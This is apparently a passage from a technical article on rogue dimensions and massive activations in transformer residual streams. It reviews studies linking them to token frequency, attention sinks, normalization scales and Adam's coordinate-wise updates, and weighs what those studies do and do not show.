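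Gurnee and colleagues checked examples by removing a neuron's contribution from one head's input and leaving everything else alone. The head's attention to the first token and the length of its output vector changed as predicted from the weights. This shows that single neurons can regulate a head, but it doesn't show how much of the regulation in the whole model is due to such neurons.

Their existence also means that massive activations do not act entirely as fixed biases. The value vector at the first token is almost fixed, but the weight a head gives it can vary from token to token, so the product of the two, which the head adds to the stream, can vary as well.

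Like entropy neurons, these neurons have a clear effect that does not require a privileged basis in the residual stream.

### Do rogue dimensions track common words?

The explanation for massive activations does not apply to coordinates that are large at most tokens, because such coordinates cannot make one token stand out in the same way. A common proposal is that these coordinates are related to word frequency.

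*Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency* (2022) found that, in BERT and RoBERTa, the magnitude of outlier coordinates at a given position correlates with how often the token there occurs in the training data. For some coordinates, this correlation and the damage from disabling them both peaked in the middle layers. For others, the damage grew towards the last layers even though the correlation weakened, so the frequency of the input token is unlikely to be the full explanation. The outliers also correlated with attention to BERT's special classification tokens, so the frequency and attention explanations overlap.

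Macocco and colleagues studied the frequency of the predicted token instead. They gave eight models 50,000 passages of 100 words from Wikipedia and asked for the next token. They called a last-layer coordinate an outlier if its median magnitude was among the top 1 per cent of all values in the layer. Then they set either these coordinates or all the others to zero:

| Model | Outlier coordinates | Accuracy, intact (%) | Without outliers (%) | Outliers only (%) |
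|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 43.0 | 34.3 | 4.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 28 | 46.6 | 41.9 | 1.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 12 | 49.2 | 41.8 | 1.2 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 24 | 52.1 | 41.0 | 7.4 |
| Qwen 14B | 38 | 49.9 | 32.2 | 1.3 |
| Stable LM 12B | 23 | 49.4 | 30.2 | 0.0 |
| OPT 13B | 4 | 42.7 | 42.5 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 9B | 6 | 48.4 | 48.0 | 0.1 |

Removing the same number of random coordinates never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 per cent. In the first five models, the kinds of errors fit the frequency explanation. Without its outliers, Pythia 12B predicted 11,116 different tokens instead of 7,504, so it relied less on common ones. With only its outliers, it predicted 195 different tokens, and about 30 per cent of its predictions were "the".

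With outliers alone, most of these models were probably less accurate than a program that always answered "the", since "the" and "a" made up 7.5 per cent of the correct answers. The logits are better evidence of the outliers' influence. In Pythia 12B, the 36 outliers together raised the logits of the tokens they favoured by about as much as the other 5,084 coordinates did.

The simplest reading is that the outliers act as a bias on the logits. Suppose a coordinate is always close to 10, and its entry in the unembedding is 0.3 for "the" and −0.1 for a rare word. It then adds about 3 to the logit of "the" and subtracts about 1 from the rare word's, which multiplies the odds of "the" against the rare word by about 55. The other coordinates have to outweigh this bias when the rare word is correct, and Macocco and colleagues conclude that they do. Token-frequency neurons can make a similar adjustment,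 but its size depends on the context.

Zero ablation removes both the mean of each outlier coordinate and its variation, so it cannot separate their contributions. Setting the coordinates to their means instead would remove only the variation. If accuracy then recovered completely, the outliers would only supply a constant preference for common tokens, while a partial recovery would show that their variation matters too. The variation may well matter, because the activations of several outliers correlate with the frequency of the predicted token.

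Frequency doesn't explain the results for the remaining three models. Removing the outliers had little effect on OPT 13B and Gemma 9B, and in OPT the outliers' contributions to the logits nearly cancelled out. Without its outliers, Stable LM lost more accuracy than any other model, but it predicted fewer different tokens (1,821 instead of 8,029), whereas the frequency explanation implies it should have predicted more.

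Macocco and colleagues note that the study of BERT and RoBERTa also found the opposite effect, a tendency to predict more frequent tokens after the outliers were removed. They attribute the conflict to differences in the models and in the criteria for outliers. It may also be that a badly damaged model predicts common tokens whichever part of it is removed, which could have happened in Stable LM too.

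It is also unclear how far findings about last-layer outliers apply to the rest of the network. Most of the last-layer outliers in Pythia 12B were not outliers in earlier layers. A coordinate that acts as a bias on the logits in the last layer may be unrelated to the six coordinates that Dettmers and colleagues found throughout a model.

### Task information in single coordinates

*Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge* (2023) proposes that outlier coordinates hold information the model needs for a particular task. To test this, the paper takes the vector a model produces for a whole sentence and finds, for each coordinate, the threshold that best divides the examples into their two classes. It then compares the accuracy of that threshold with the accuracy of a classifier that uses the entire vector.

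One of the tasks, QNLI, is to decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. In BERT, replacing the full classifier with a threshold on the largest outlier coordinate reduced performance by 22.26 per cent, but a threshold on the fifth largest reduced it by only 0.56 per cent. Coordinates with higher variance tended to perform better. In a few cases, a single coordinate did better than the full classifier.

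One coordinate can thus contain nearly all the information needed for a yes-or-no decision. But training a model on such a task pushes the two classes apart, and this separation becomes a major source of variance in the sentence vectors. Any coordinate with a large component along the separating direction will therefore have high variance, so the correlation between variance and performance does not show that the coordinate had this role before the model learned the task.

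Experiments by Kovaleva and colleagues suggest that BERT comes to rely on coordinates 308 and 381 when they are available, but can learn language tasks almost as well without them. When they disabled the two coordinates after training BERT on a task, its score fell by between 8.6 and 44.1 points, depending on the task. When they disabled the coordinates before training it on the task, scores fell by at most 2.9 points.

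### Geometry around the predicted token

Two accounts from August 2026 describe another kind of structure in the residual stream, organized around the *prediction direction*, the unembedding row for the token the model is about to predict. Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, calls this structure privileged but distinguishes it from the coordinate axes. The prediction direction changes with the prediction and, like every row of the unembedding, rotates with the stream, so it is not a privileged basis and does not depend on rogue dimensions.

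The method first removes the component of each stream vector along the prediction direction. It then finds the few directions in which the remaining vectors vary most across prompts, and then a second group with the next highest variance. In 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters, the number of directions in the first group did not grow with the width of the stream.

Guda then scrambled one group at a time while ten of the models generated text, applying a fixed random rotation within the group at every step. Scrambling the first group changed the first generated token for 64 per cent of the prompts. Scrambling the second group typically left the text unchanged for the first several tokens, and scrambling a random set of 12 directions left it unchanged for about 23.

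The order may simply reflect variance. The first group has the highest variance by construction, so rotating it usually moves the stream vector further than rotating the second group does. To show that the prediction direction matters, one would have to repeat the procedure starting from another token's direction and get a different result. In a forum post about the preprint, Guda lists the same comparison among the tests still to do for a related geometric finding, and concedes that the random set of directions is not an entirely clean control.

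The prediction direction is 84 to 87 degrees away from the main directions of variance, which Guda finds striking. These angles are not evidence that the model separates its predictions from the directions of high variance, because almost any two directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. In a stream with 4,096 coordinates, a random direction would typically be within about one degree of perpendicular to any given direction, so the measured angles are slightly smaller than chance would produce.

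The preprint and the post have the same author, so the post does not independently confirm the preprint. Neither reports a replication by anyone else, although the code is public. The behavioural tests intervened at only one depth, about 70 per cent of the way through each network. The largest model was an exception. Scrambling the second group changed its first token for 36.2 per cent of prompts, compared with 28.8 per cent for the first group.

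## Why rogue dimensions lie on coordinate axes

The functions that researchers have proposed for rogue dimensions explain why the residual stream has a component much larger than the rest, but not why that component lies along a coordinate axis. Chance cannot explain the alignment either. In a stream with 1,280 coordinates, a random direction typically has a component along each axis of only 1/√1280, or about 0.028, of its length. The probability that it has a component along any axis as large as half its length is practically zero.

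Methods for compressing models show that why a component is large is a separate question from why it lies on a coordinate axis. *QuaRot* rotates a trained model so that no coordinate is extreme, then stores its weights and activations in 4 bits. This raises LLaMA2 70B's perplexity by at most 0.47. But *OffQ* (2026) points out that activations still vary too much after such rotations for reliable 4-bit storage. Rotation moves a large component off the axes but doesn't reduce its length.

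### The kurtosis test

In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage and colleagues investigated what caused the alignment in a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 residual stream coordinates. They counted the coordinates whose values exceeded 6 in magnitude. Because that count depends on the threshold, they also measured kurtosis, which doesn't require one.

Kurtosis here describes how the entries of one token's stream vector vary across coordinates, whereas in earlier sections it described how one neuron's activation varies across tokens. Elhage and colleagues calculated it for many tokens and averaged the results.

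"Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream" argues that the kurtosis of a residual stream vector's entries should be 3, the value for a Gaussian distribution, if the basis is not privileged. Each feature then has a random direction, which one can generate by drawing every coordinate independently from the same Gaussian distribution and rescaling the vector to length 1. The coordinates of each feature direction therefore look like a Gaussian sample. This remains true after multiplying each direction by its feature's strength and adding several features together, so the entries of the stream vector should look like a Gaussian sample too.

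The measured kurtosis values were far above 3. Applying a fixed random rotation to the same activations reduced the kurtosis to almost exactly 3. Suppose, for example, that 1,279 entries come from a Gaussian with variance 1 and the last entry is 50. The kurtosis is about 560. After a random rotation, the large component contributes only about 1.4 to a typical entry, and the kurtosis falls to about 3.

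A kurtosis above 3 implies a privileged basis, but a kurtosis of 3 does not rule one out. The kurtosis would be 3 if the features aligned perfectly with the axes, one per axis, and their strengths were Gaussian. Elhage and colleagues consider this unlikely because they expect many features to be sparse. The kurtosis test also cannot detect a large component that lies off the axes.

An identity in the work of He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, shows exactly how size and alignment are related. Take n token vectors x_1, …, x_n with d coordinates, scaled so that the average squared entry is 1. Let s_j be the root mean square of coordinate j across the tokens, and let K be the average of s_j⁴ over the coordinates. K is 1 if all coordinates have the same typical size, and d if a single coordinate contains everything. Then

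n² d K + Σ_(i≠j) c_ij² = Σ_(α,β) (x_α · x_β)²

where c_ij is the product of coordinates i and j, summed over the tokens. The right side contains only dot products between token vectors, so rotating the stream does not change it. Rotation can only shift the total between the two terms on the left.

If all the tokens have the same vector, the right side is n²d². If that vector lies along an axis, K is d and every c_ij is zero. If it has a random direction, K is about 3 and the c_ij terms account for the rest of the total. A large component shared by many tokens makes extreme coordinates possible, but whether they occur depends on its direction relative to the axes. He et al. found that in models trained with a variant of Adam, the layers with the most similar token vectors tended to have the highest K, but the link depended on the type of optimizer.

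### Ruling out normalization and rounding

Rogue dimensions can arise without LayerNorm's dependence on the coordinate axes, which comes from its mean subtraction and learned scales. Elhage and colleagues replaced LayerNorm with a version that skips the subtraction and has one learned scale for the whole vector, so that it treats all directions alike. Models with this version performed just as well, and their activations had, if anything, heavier tails. But the modified version still divides by the root mean square, so normalization could contribute in another way.

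The next possible explanation was floating-point rounding. Adding numbers of very different sizes loses precision, so a model might benefit from keeping large and small features in separate coordinates. Rotating a trained model had already shown that rounding makes almost no difference after training. But gradients can also differ by many orders of magnitude, so rounding could still favour the axes during training.

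To test this, they trained two models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers. In the *shared-rotation* model, every layer applied the same rotation when it read from the stream and reversed it when it wrote. In the *independent-rotations* model, every read and every write had its own rotation. The neighbouring weight matrices can absorb these rotations, so both models could learn the same functions as an ordinary one. Within about a billion tokens of training, their losses matched the ordinary model's.

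| Model | Kurtosis in the stream's coordinates | Kurtosis in the layers' coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | far above 3 | the same coordinates |
| Shared rotation | about 3 | far above 3 |
| Independent rotations | about 3 | slightly above 3, mainly in early layers |

In the shared-rotation model, the extreme values followed the axes of the weight matrices. If rounding in the stream had caused the alignment, they should have followed the stream's own axes instead. In the independent-rotations model, the layers shared no axes, and the effect almost disappeared. Elhage and colleagues infer that a single layer contributes little and that rogue dimensions develop when many layers share the same axes.

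The strongest remaining candidate for the cause was Adam, the optimizer, which adjusts each weight separately. Elhage and colleagues only provisionally concluded that Adam was the cause, because they had got there by ruling out other explanations. They had not trained a model with a different optimizer, and they acknowledged that there might be a cause they had not identified.

### Why Adam depends on the axes

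Plain gradient descent subtracts a multiple of the gradient from the weights. Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, m for its gradient and v for its squared gradient, and subtracts

η m / (√v + ε)

where η is the learning rate and ε is a small constant. Dividing by √v means that a weight with small gradients can change as fast as one with large gradients.

Both averages start at zero, and Adam corrects for this. At the first step, the corrected m is the gradient g and the corrected v is g². If we ignore ε, every weight with a nonzero gradient changes by exactly η. Suppose two weights have the gradient (5, 0). Apart from its sign and the learning rate, Adam's step is (1, 0), which is along the same axis as the gradient. If we rotate the problem so that the gradient becomes (4, 3), gradient descent moves along (4, 3), which is the same step as before in the new coordinates. Adam's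 step is (1, 1), which becomes (1.4, 0.2) instead of (1, 0) when we rotate it back, so the choice of coordinates has changed what the model learns.

An optimizer is *rotationally equivariant* if rotating the starting weights applies the same rotation to the weights at every later step of training. If the optimizer is equivariant, the architecture treats all rotations of the stream alike, and the random starting weights favour no direction, then every orientation of the final model is equally likely, so a large component has almost no chance of lying on an axis.

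Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, worked out which optimizers give the same result whether the coordinates are rotated before or after an update. Gradient descent has this property, with or without momentum, because momentum only adds up past gradients with fixed weights. Adam lacks it because Adam squares each coordinate of the gradient, and squaring before rotating gives a different result from squaring after. For Adam, the property holds only for reorderings of the coordinates and changes of sign. RMSProp, Lion and Adafactor also rescale gradients coordinate by coordinate and lack the property, but a version of Adam that divides all gradients by one shared number has it.

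Muon, a newer optimizer, also passes. It writes the gradient matrix as its singular value decomposition UΣV^⊤ and uses UV^⊤ as the step, which sets every nonzero singular value to 1. Rotating the gradient rotates U or V and hence the step. For rules that use only the current gradient matrix G, Singh gives an exact condition: the step must have the form

H(G G^⊤) G

where H can be any matrix-valued function. A rotation Q turns G into GQ but leaves GG^⊤ unchanged, since QQ^⊤ is the identity, so the step also gains a factor of Q.

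Singh's experiments concern rotations inside products of two matrices, such as the query and key matrices of an attention head. In one experiment, copies of a transformer began with the same function but differently rotated queries and keys. When trained with Adam, the copies diverged at the first step, and by the end of training their query-key products were 56 per cent apart. When trained with gradient descent, they kept computing the same function, apart from the effects of tiny numerical perturbations. This shows that the axes affect what Adam learns in a transformer, but it doesn't show that they cause rogue dimensions. The same algebra does apply to the residual stream, though, because rotating it also multiplies whole weight matrices by a rotation.

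### Replacing Adam

In 2024, two researchers compared Adam with SGD (gradient descent on small batches of text) with momentum. They used each to train the same 12-million-parameter transformer on TinyStories, a collection of simple synthetic children's stories. The excess kurtosis rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near 0 with SGD. SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

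They wrote that the result "conclusively" shows that Adam is the cause. The evidence is strong for this model, because only the training method changed and the losses were equal, so the SGD model did not lack rogue dimensions simply because it had learned less. But results from one tiny model trained on very simple text cannot establish the cause in models hundreds or thousands of times larger. The comparison also doesn't show that Adam produces rogue dimensions regardless of the architecture, only that replacing Adam can remove them.

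Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, compared more optimizers on GPT-2 models with 130 million parameters, trained on web text. In this comparison all models had a single normalization scale, no biases and a modified softmax that lets an attention head's weights sum to less than 1:

| Optimizer | Kurtosis | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 140.0 | 432.0 | 26.6 |
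| RMSProp | 70.5 | 302.2 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum, 8 times as long | 5.0 | 17.8 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum, 8 times as long | 3.2 | 13.1 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | 3.0 | 43.5 | 26.8 |

RMSProp divides by √v as Adam does but does not average the gradients, while SGD with momentum only averages them. The large difference in kurtosis between these optimizers suggests that the division matters most. Momentum does not depend on the choice of basis, so SGD's kurtosis of 5.0 may reflect a smaller cause that remains without the division.

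Kaul and colleagues designed OrthoAdam, which keeps Adam's division but performs it along different axes. It draws a fixed random rotation for each weight matrix before training. At every step, it rotates the gradient, calculates Adam's step in the rotated coordinates and rotates the step back. With the rotation from the earlier example, its step for the gradient (5, 0) is (1.4, 0.2). OrthoAdam still depends on a choice of axes, but those axes differ from one weight matrix to the next and are unrelated to the stream's coordinates, much as in the model with independent rotations.

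He and colleagues reached a similar result using SOAP, an optimizer that runs Adam in coordinates derived from the gradients. They trained models with 125 million parameters and ordinary LayerNorm. With AdamW, a common variant of Adam, the average K was 61.4 and the perplexity was 15.40. With SOAP, they were 5.1 and 14.80. The comparison is informative because SOAP keeps Adam's separate step sizes and changes only the coordinates in which it applies them.

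Making Adam less adaptive also helps reduce K. Suppose two weights have steady gradients of 10^−4 and 10^−6. With the usual ε of 10^−8, both take steps of almost the full size η. With an ε of 10^−5, the first takes a step of about 0.91η and the second only 0.09η, so the steps become more like those of gradient descent. Raising ε reduced K in most of the models He and colleagues tested. In a model with 7 billion parameters, peak K fell from over 600 to under 10, but the model also learned much more slowly. Smaller learning rates reduced K as well, sometimes without slowing training.

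### Other conditions for rogue dimensions

Replacing Adam with OrthoAdam did not always keep the kurtosis low. When Kaul and colleagues kept OrthoAdam but restored a separate normalization scale for each coordinate, the kurtosis rose from 3.0 to 380.9, compared with 230.4 under Adam. With LayerNorm, it rose to 188.4, compared with 244.7 under Adam. OrthoAdam therefore brought little or no benefit in these models. In a small model with the Llama 2 architecture, using OrthoAdam without the modified softmax left the kurtosis of tokens after the first at about 170.

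The normalization scales are a plausible second cause of the alignment. Each scale applies to a single coordinate, so the scales distinguish the axes during training whatever the optimizer. Elhage and colleagues found rogue dimensions in models without these scales, but they trained with Adam. Either Adam or the scales may therefore be enough alone in some models.

Adam does not always produce rogue dimensions. Bobby He and colleagues removed the normalization layers from the main path of the transformer. To keep training stable, they also reduced the size of each layer's contribution to the residual stream and added a mechanism that stops attention from concentrating on a single token. A 7-billion-parameter version trained with AdamW had a peak K below 10, compared with 600 for the ordinary model, at about the same loss. They suggest that the extreme values in large language models come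 from the combination of normalization layers and optimizers like Adam. The 7-billion-parameter model was trained on only 6 billion tokens, far fewer than a commercial model of that size would use, but a 1.2-billion-parameter model gave a similar result after 90 billion tokens.

In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested several changes together on models with 1.4 billion parameters. They replaced Adam with Muon except for the embeddings, where Muon would have slowed training further. They also used a single normalization scale and placed one learned matrix after the embedding and another before the unembedding. These matrices can spread a large coordinate in the embeddings over many directions, and they can be merged into the embedding and unembedding after training.

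After 100 billion training tokens, the excess kurtosis was 1,818.56 with Adam, 1,575.12 with Muon alone, and 0.04 with Muon and both architectural changes. Using Muon for the embeddings too, without the architectural changes, left it at 361.35, so removing Adam entirely did not by itself remove the rogue dimensions. Adding just one of the architectural changes to Muon reduced the kurtosis, but outliers still formed. Park and colleagues suggest that once outliers form anywhere in the network, they spread through all of it. The full combination also prevented outliers in a run of one trillion tokens, with about 2 per cent more training time than Adam.

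Architecture and scaling also affect extreme activation values. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) reports lower activation kurtosis in models with linear attention, which has no softmax, than in ordinary transformers. *μnit Scaling* (2025) reports no outliers in the inputs to the attention and MLP blocks of models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, trained using a different scheme for scaling weights and activations, but it does not identify the mechanism that produces outliers in ordinary models. Neither comparison distinguishes the effect of a component's size from the effect of its alignment with the coordinate axes.

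### Do models lose anything without rogue dimensions?

In most of these experiments, preventing rogue dimensions from forming did not make predictions worse, which suggests that models don't need them. The largest GPT-2 model that Kaul and colleagues trained, with 1.4 billion parameters, had a perplexity of 13.4 with the usual softmax and Adam, and 13.3 with their modified softmax and OrthoAdam. The kurtosis after the first token fell from 351.9 to 3.0. Park and colleagues reported an average score on ten benchmarks of 41.5 with Adam and 41.4 with their three changes.

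Both Kovaleva and colleagues and Dettmers and colleagues severely damaged trained models by disabling their rogue dimensions, but a model that never develops these dimensions can adapt to their absence.

The evidence is less clear on whether models need a large component in *some* direction. The independent-rotations model had a kurtosis near 3, which is compatible with large components off the axes. But in the model with 1.4 billion parameters, Kaul and colleagues reduced the activations' size as well as their alignment with the axes. The largest activation at the first token, averaged over layers, fell from 56,798 to 182. Rotation alone would have spread a component of 56,798 over 2,000 coordinates, leaving about 1,270 in a typical one. The modified softmax probably accounts for part of the reduction, because it lets attention heads switch off without a sink.

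*A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang et al., 2026) argues that the model can use one large coordinate to control the size of all the other coordinates in the residual stream through normalization. If one of 2,048 coordinates has the value 100 and the others have a magnitude of 1, normalization shrinks the others to about 0.41. If the large coordinate grows to 200, they shrink to 0.22.

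In one of their models, most normalization scales were close to 1, but the scale of the rogue dimension fell as low as 0.004. In the example, normalization turns the value 100 into about 41, and a scale of 0.004 reduces that to 0.16. The coordinate therefore affects the divisor but adds almost nothing to the next layer's input. This fits the idea that the coordinate adjusts the size of other values instead of carrying information about the text.

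Qiu and colleagues tested this with models of 2 billion parameters. Limiting all stream values to 100 made training fail. They then gave the attention layers learned gates, which can reduce a layer's output directly. With these gates, training succeeded even with a limit of 10, though the loss was 0.003 higher than without the limit. When they also added gates after the normalization layers, so the model could rescale its values without a large coordinate, the largest activation fell from about 2,800 to 430 and the loss fell from 1.957 to 1.951. Rescaling therefore seems useful, but a model can do it without a rogue dimension.

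This explains why a component grows but only partly why it lies on an axis. If normalization has a separate scale for each coordinate, a model can suppress the large component afterwards by reducing one number, but only if the component lies on an axis. This could be why OrthoAdam failed in models with such scales. It cannot explain the alignment in models with a single scale, where only the next weight matrix can suppress the component, and that matrix can do so in any direction.

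Models without rogue dimensions also perform better at low precision. After training on a trillion tokens, Park and colleagues' model scored 35.7 on the ten benchmarks with its weights and activations stored in 4 bits, compared with 26.5 for a model trained with Adam. Their model still had attention sinks, but no massive activations. When Baroni and colleagues removed LayerNorm from GPT-2 medium, the first token's vector no longer grew much longer than the others, but the rate of attention sinks fell only from about 55 to 45 per cent. Sinks therefore do not require huge values in the residual stream, although the two usually occur together.

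### What remains unexplained

Nobody has shown how Adam's updates bring a large component onto an axis. The example with the gradient (4, 3) shows that Adam treats the axes differently from other directions, but it doesn't explain alignment. Adam's first step even seems to work against alignment, since it is still (1, 1) when the gradient is (4.9, 0.1), almost parallel to the first axis. Because a single step tends to spread changes over the coordinates, the alignment must come from something that happens over many steps.

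One possibility is that Adam takes larger steps for weights with consistent gradients, since it scales each weight's step separately. If a weight's gradient is always 0.001, Adam changes the weight by the full step size η every time. If another weight's gradient alternates between 1 and −1, the running average m nearly cancels, and with typical settings the steps are only about 0.05η. If lengthening the stream vector is useful at almost every token, the weights that write to the coordinate with the most consistent gradient would grow fastest. As the vector gets longer, normalization makes the gradients smaller, which slows gradient descent but hardly affects Adam. None of the experiments described here tested this explanation, and it does not account for why growth should concentrate in so few coordinates.

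He et al. divided each training step's effect on K into terms with different powers of the learning rate and found that K grew mainly through the higher-order terms. This fits the observation that smaller learning rates limit K's growth, since cutting the rate to a third cuts a quadratic term to a ninth. The analysis describes when K grows, but explaining why particular coordinates become extreme would also require following the individual weights.

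Kaul and colleagues found a kurtosis of 323.0 with OrthoAdam, a single normalization scale and the ordinary softmax, which is especially hard to explain. The ordinary softmax encourages the model to make the first token's vector large, but a large vector in a random direction would have a kurtosis of about 3. Neither OrthoAdam nor a single scale favours the stream's axes, so something else must have aligned the vector with them.

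It is also unclear how easily training can reverse the alignment. Switching to an equivariant optimizer may not undo it, because such an optimizer treats all directions alike and so does not specifically push an existing component off the axes. In *S2D*, Chavan, Lele and colleagues (2026) found that switching to Muon did little to reduce large activations in an image model originally trained with AdamW. Their method adds a penalty during further training that falls mainly on the largest singular values of the weight matrices. With an exponent of 3, for example, the penalty pulls a singular value of 10 down a thousand times as strongly as a singular value of 1, compared with ten times as strongly for ordinary weight decay.

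This reduced the large activations and improved 4-bit image classification accuracy by up to 7 per cent. But rotating a weight matrix does not change its singular values, so the method addresses the size of activations rather than their alignment with the axes. Chavan and colleagues also measured activations inside the MLP layers, where the nonlinearity already privileges the axes, so their results provide little evidence about the residual stream.

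Even a full explanation of rogue dimensions might not apply to ordinary features. In the earlier example with a kurtosis of 560, a single entry produced almost all of the excess, and the other 1,279 showed no alignment. Recalculating the kurtosis of real models without their most extreme coordinates would show whether the rest of the stream also has heavy tails. Comparisons between models with different random seeds found little sign of shared axes in the stream as a whole, which suggests that Adam's effect may be limited to a few coordinates.
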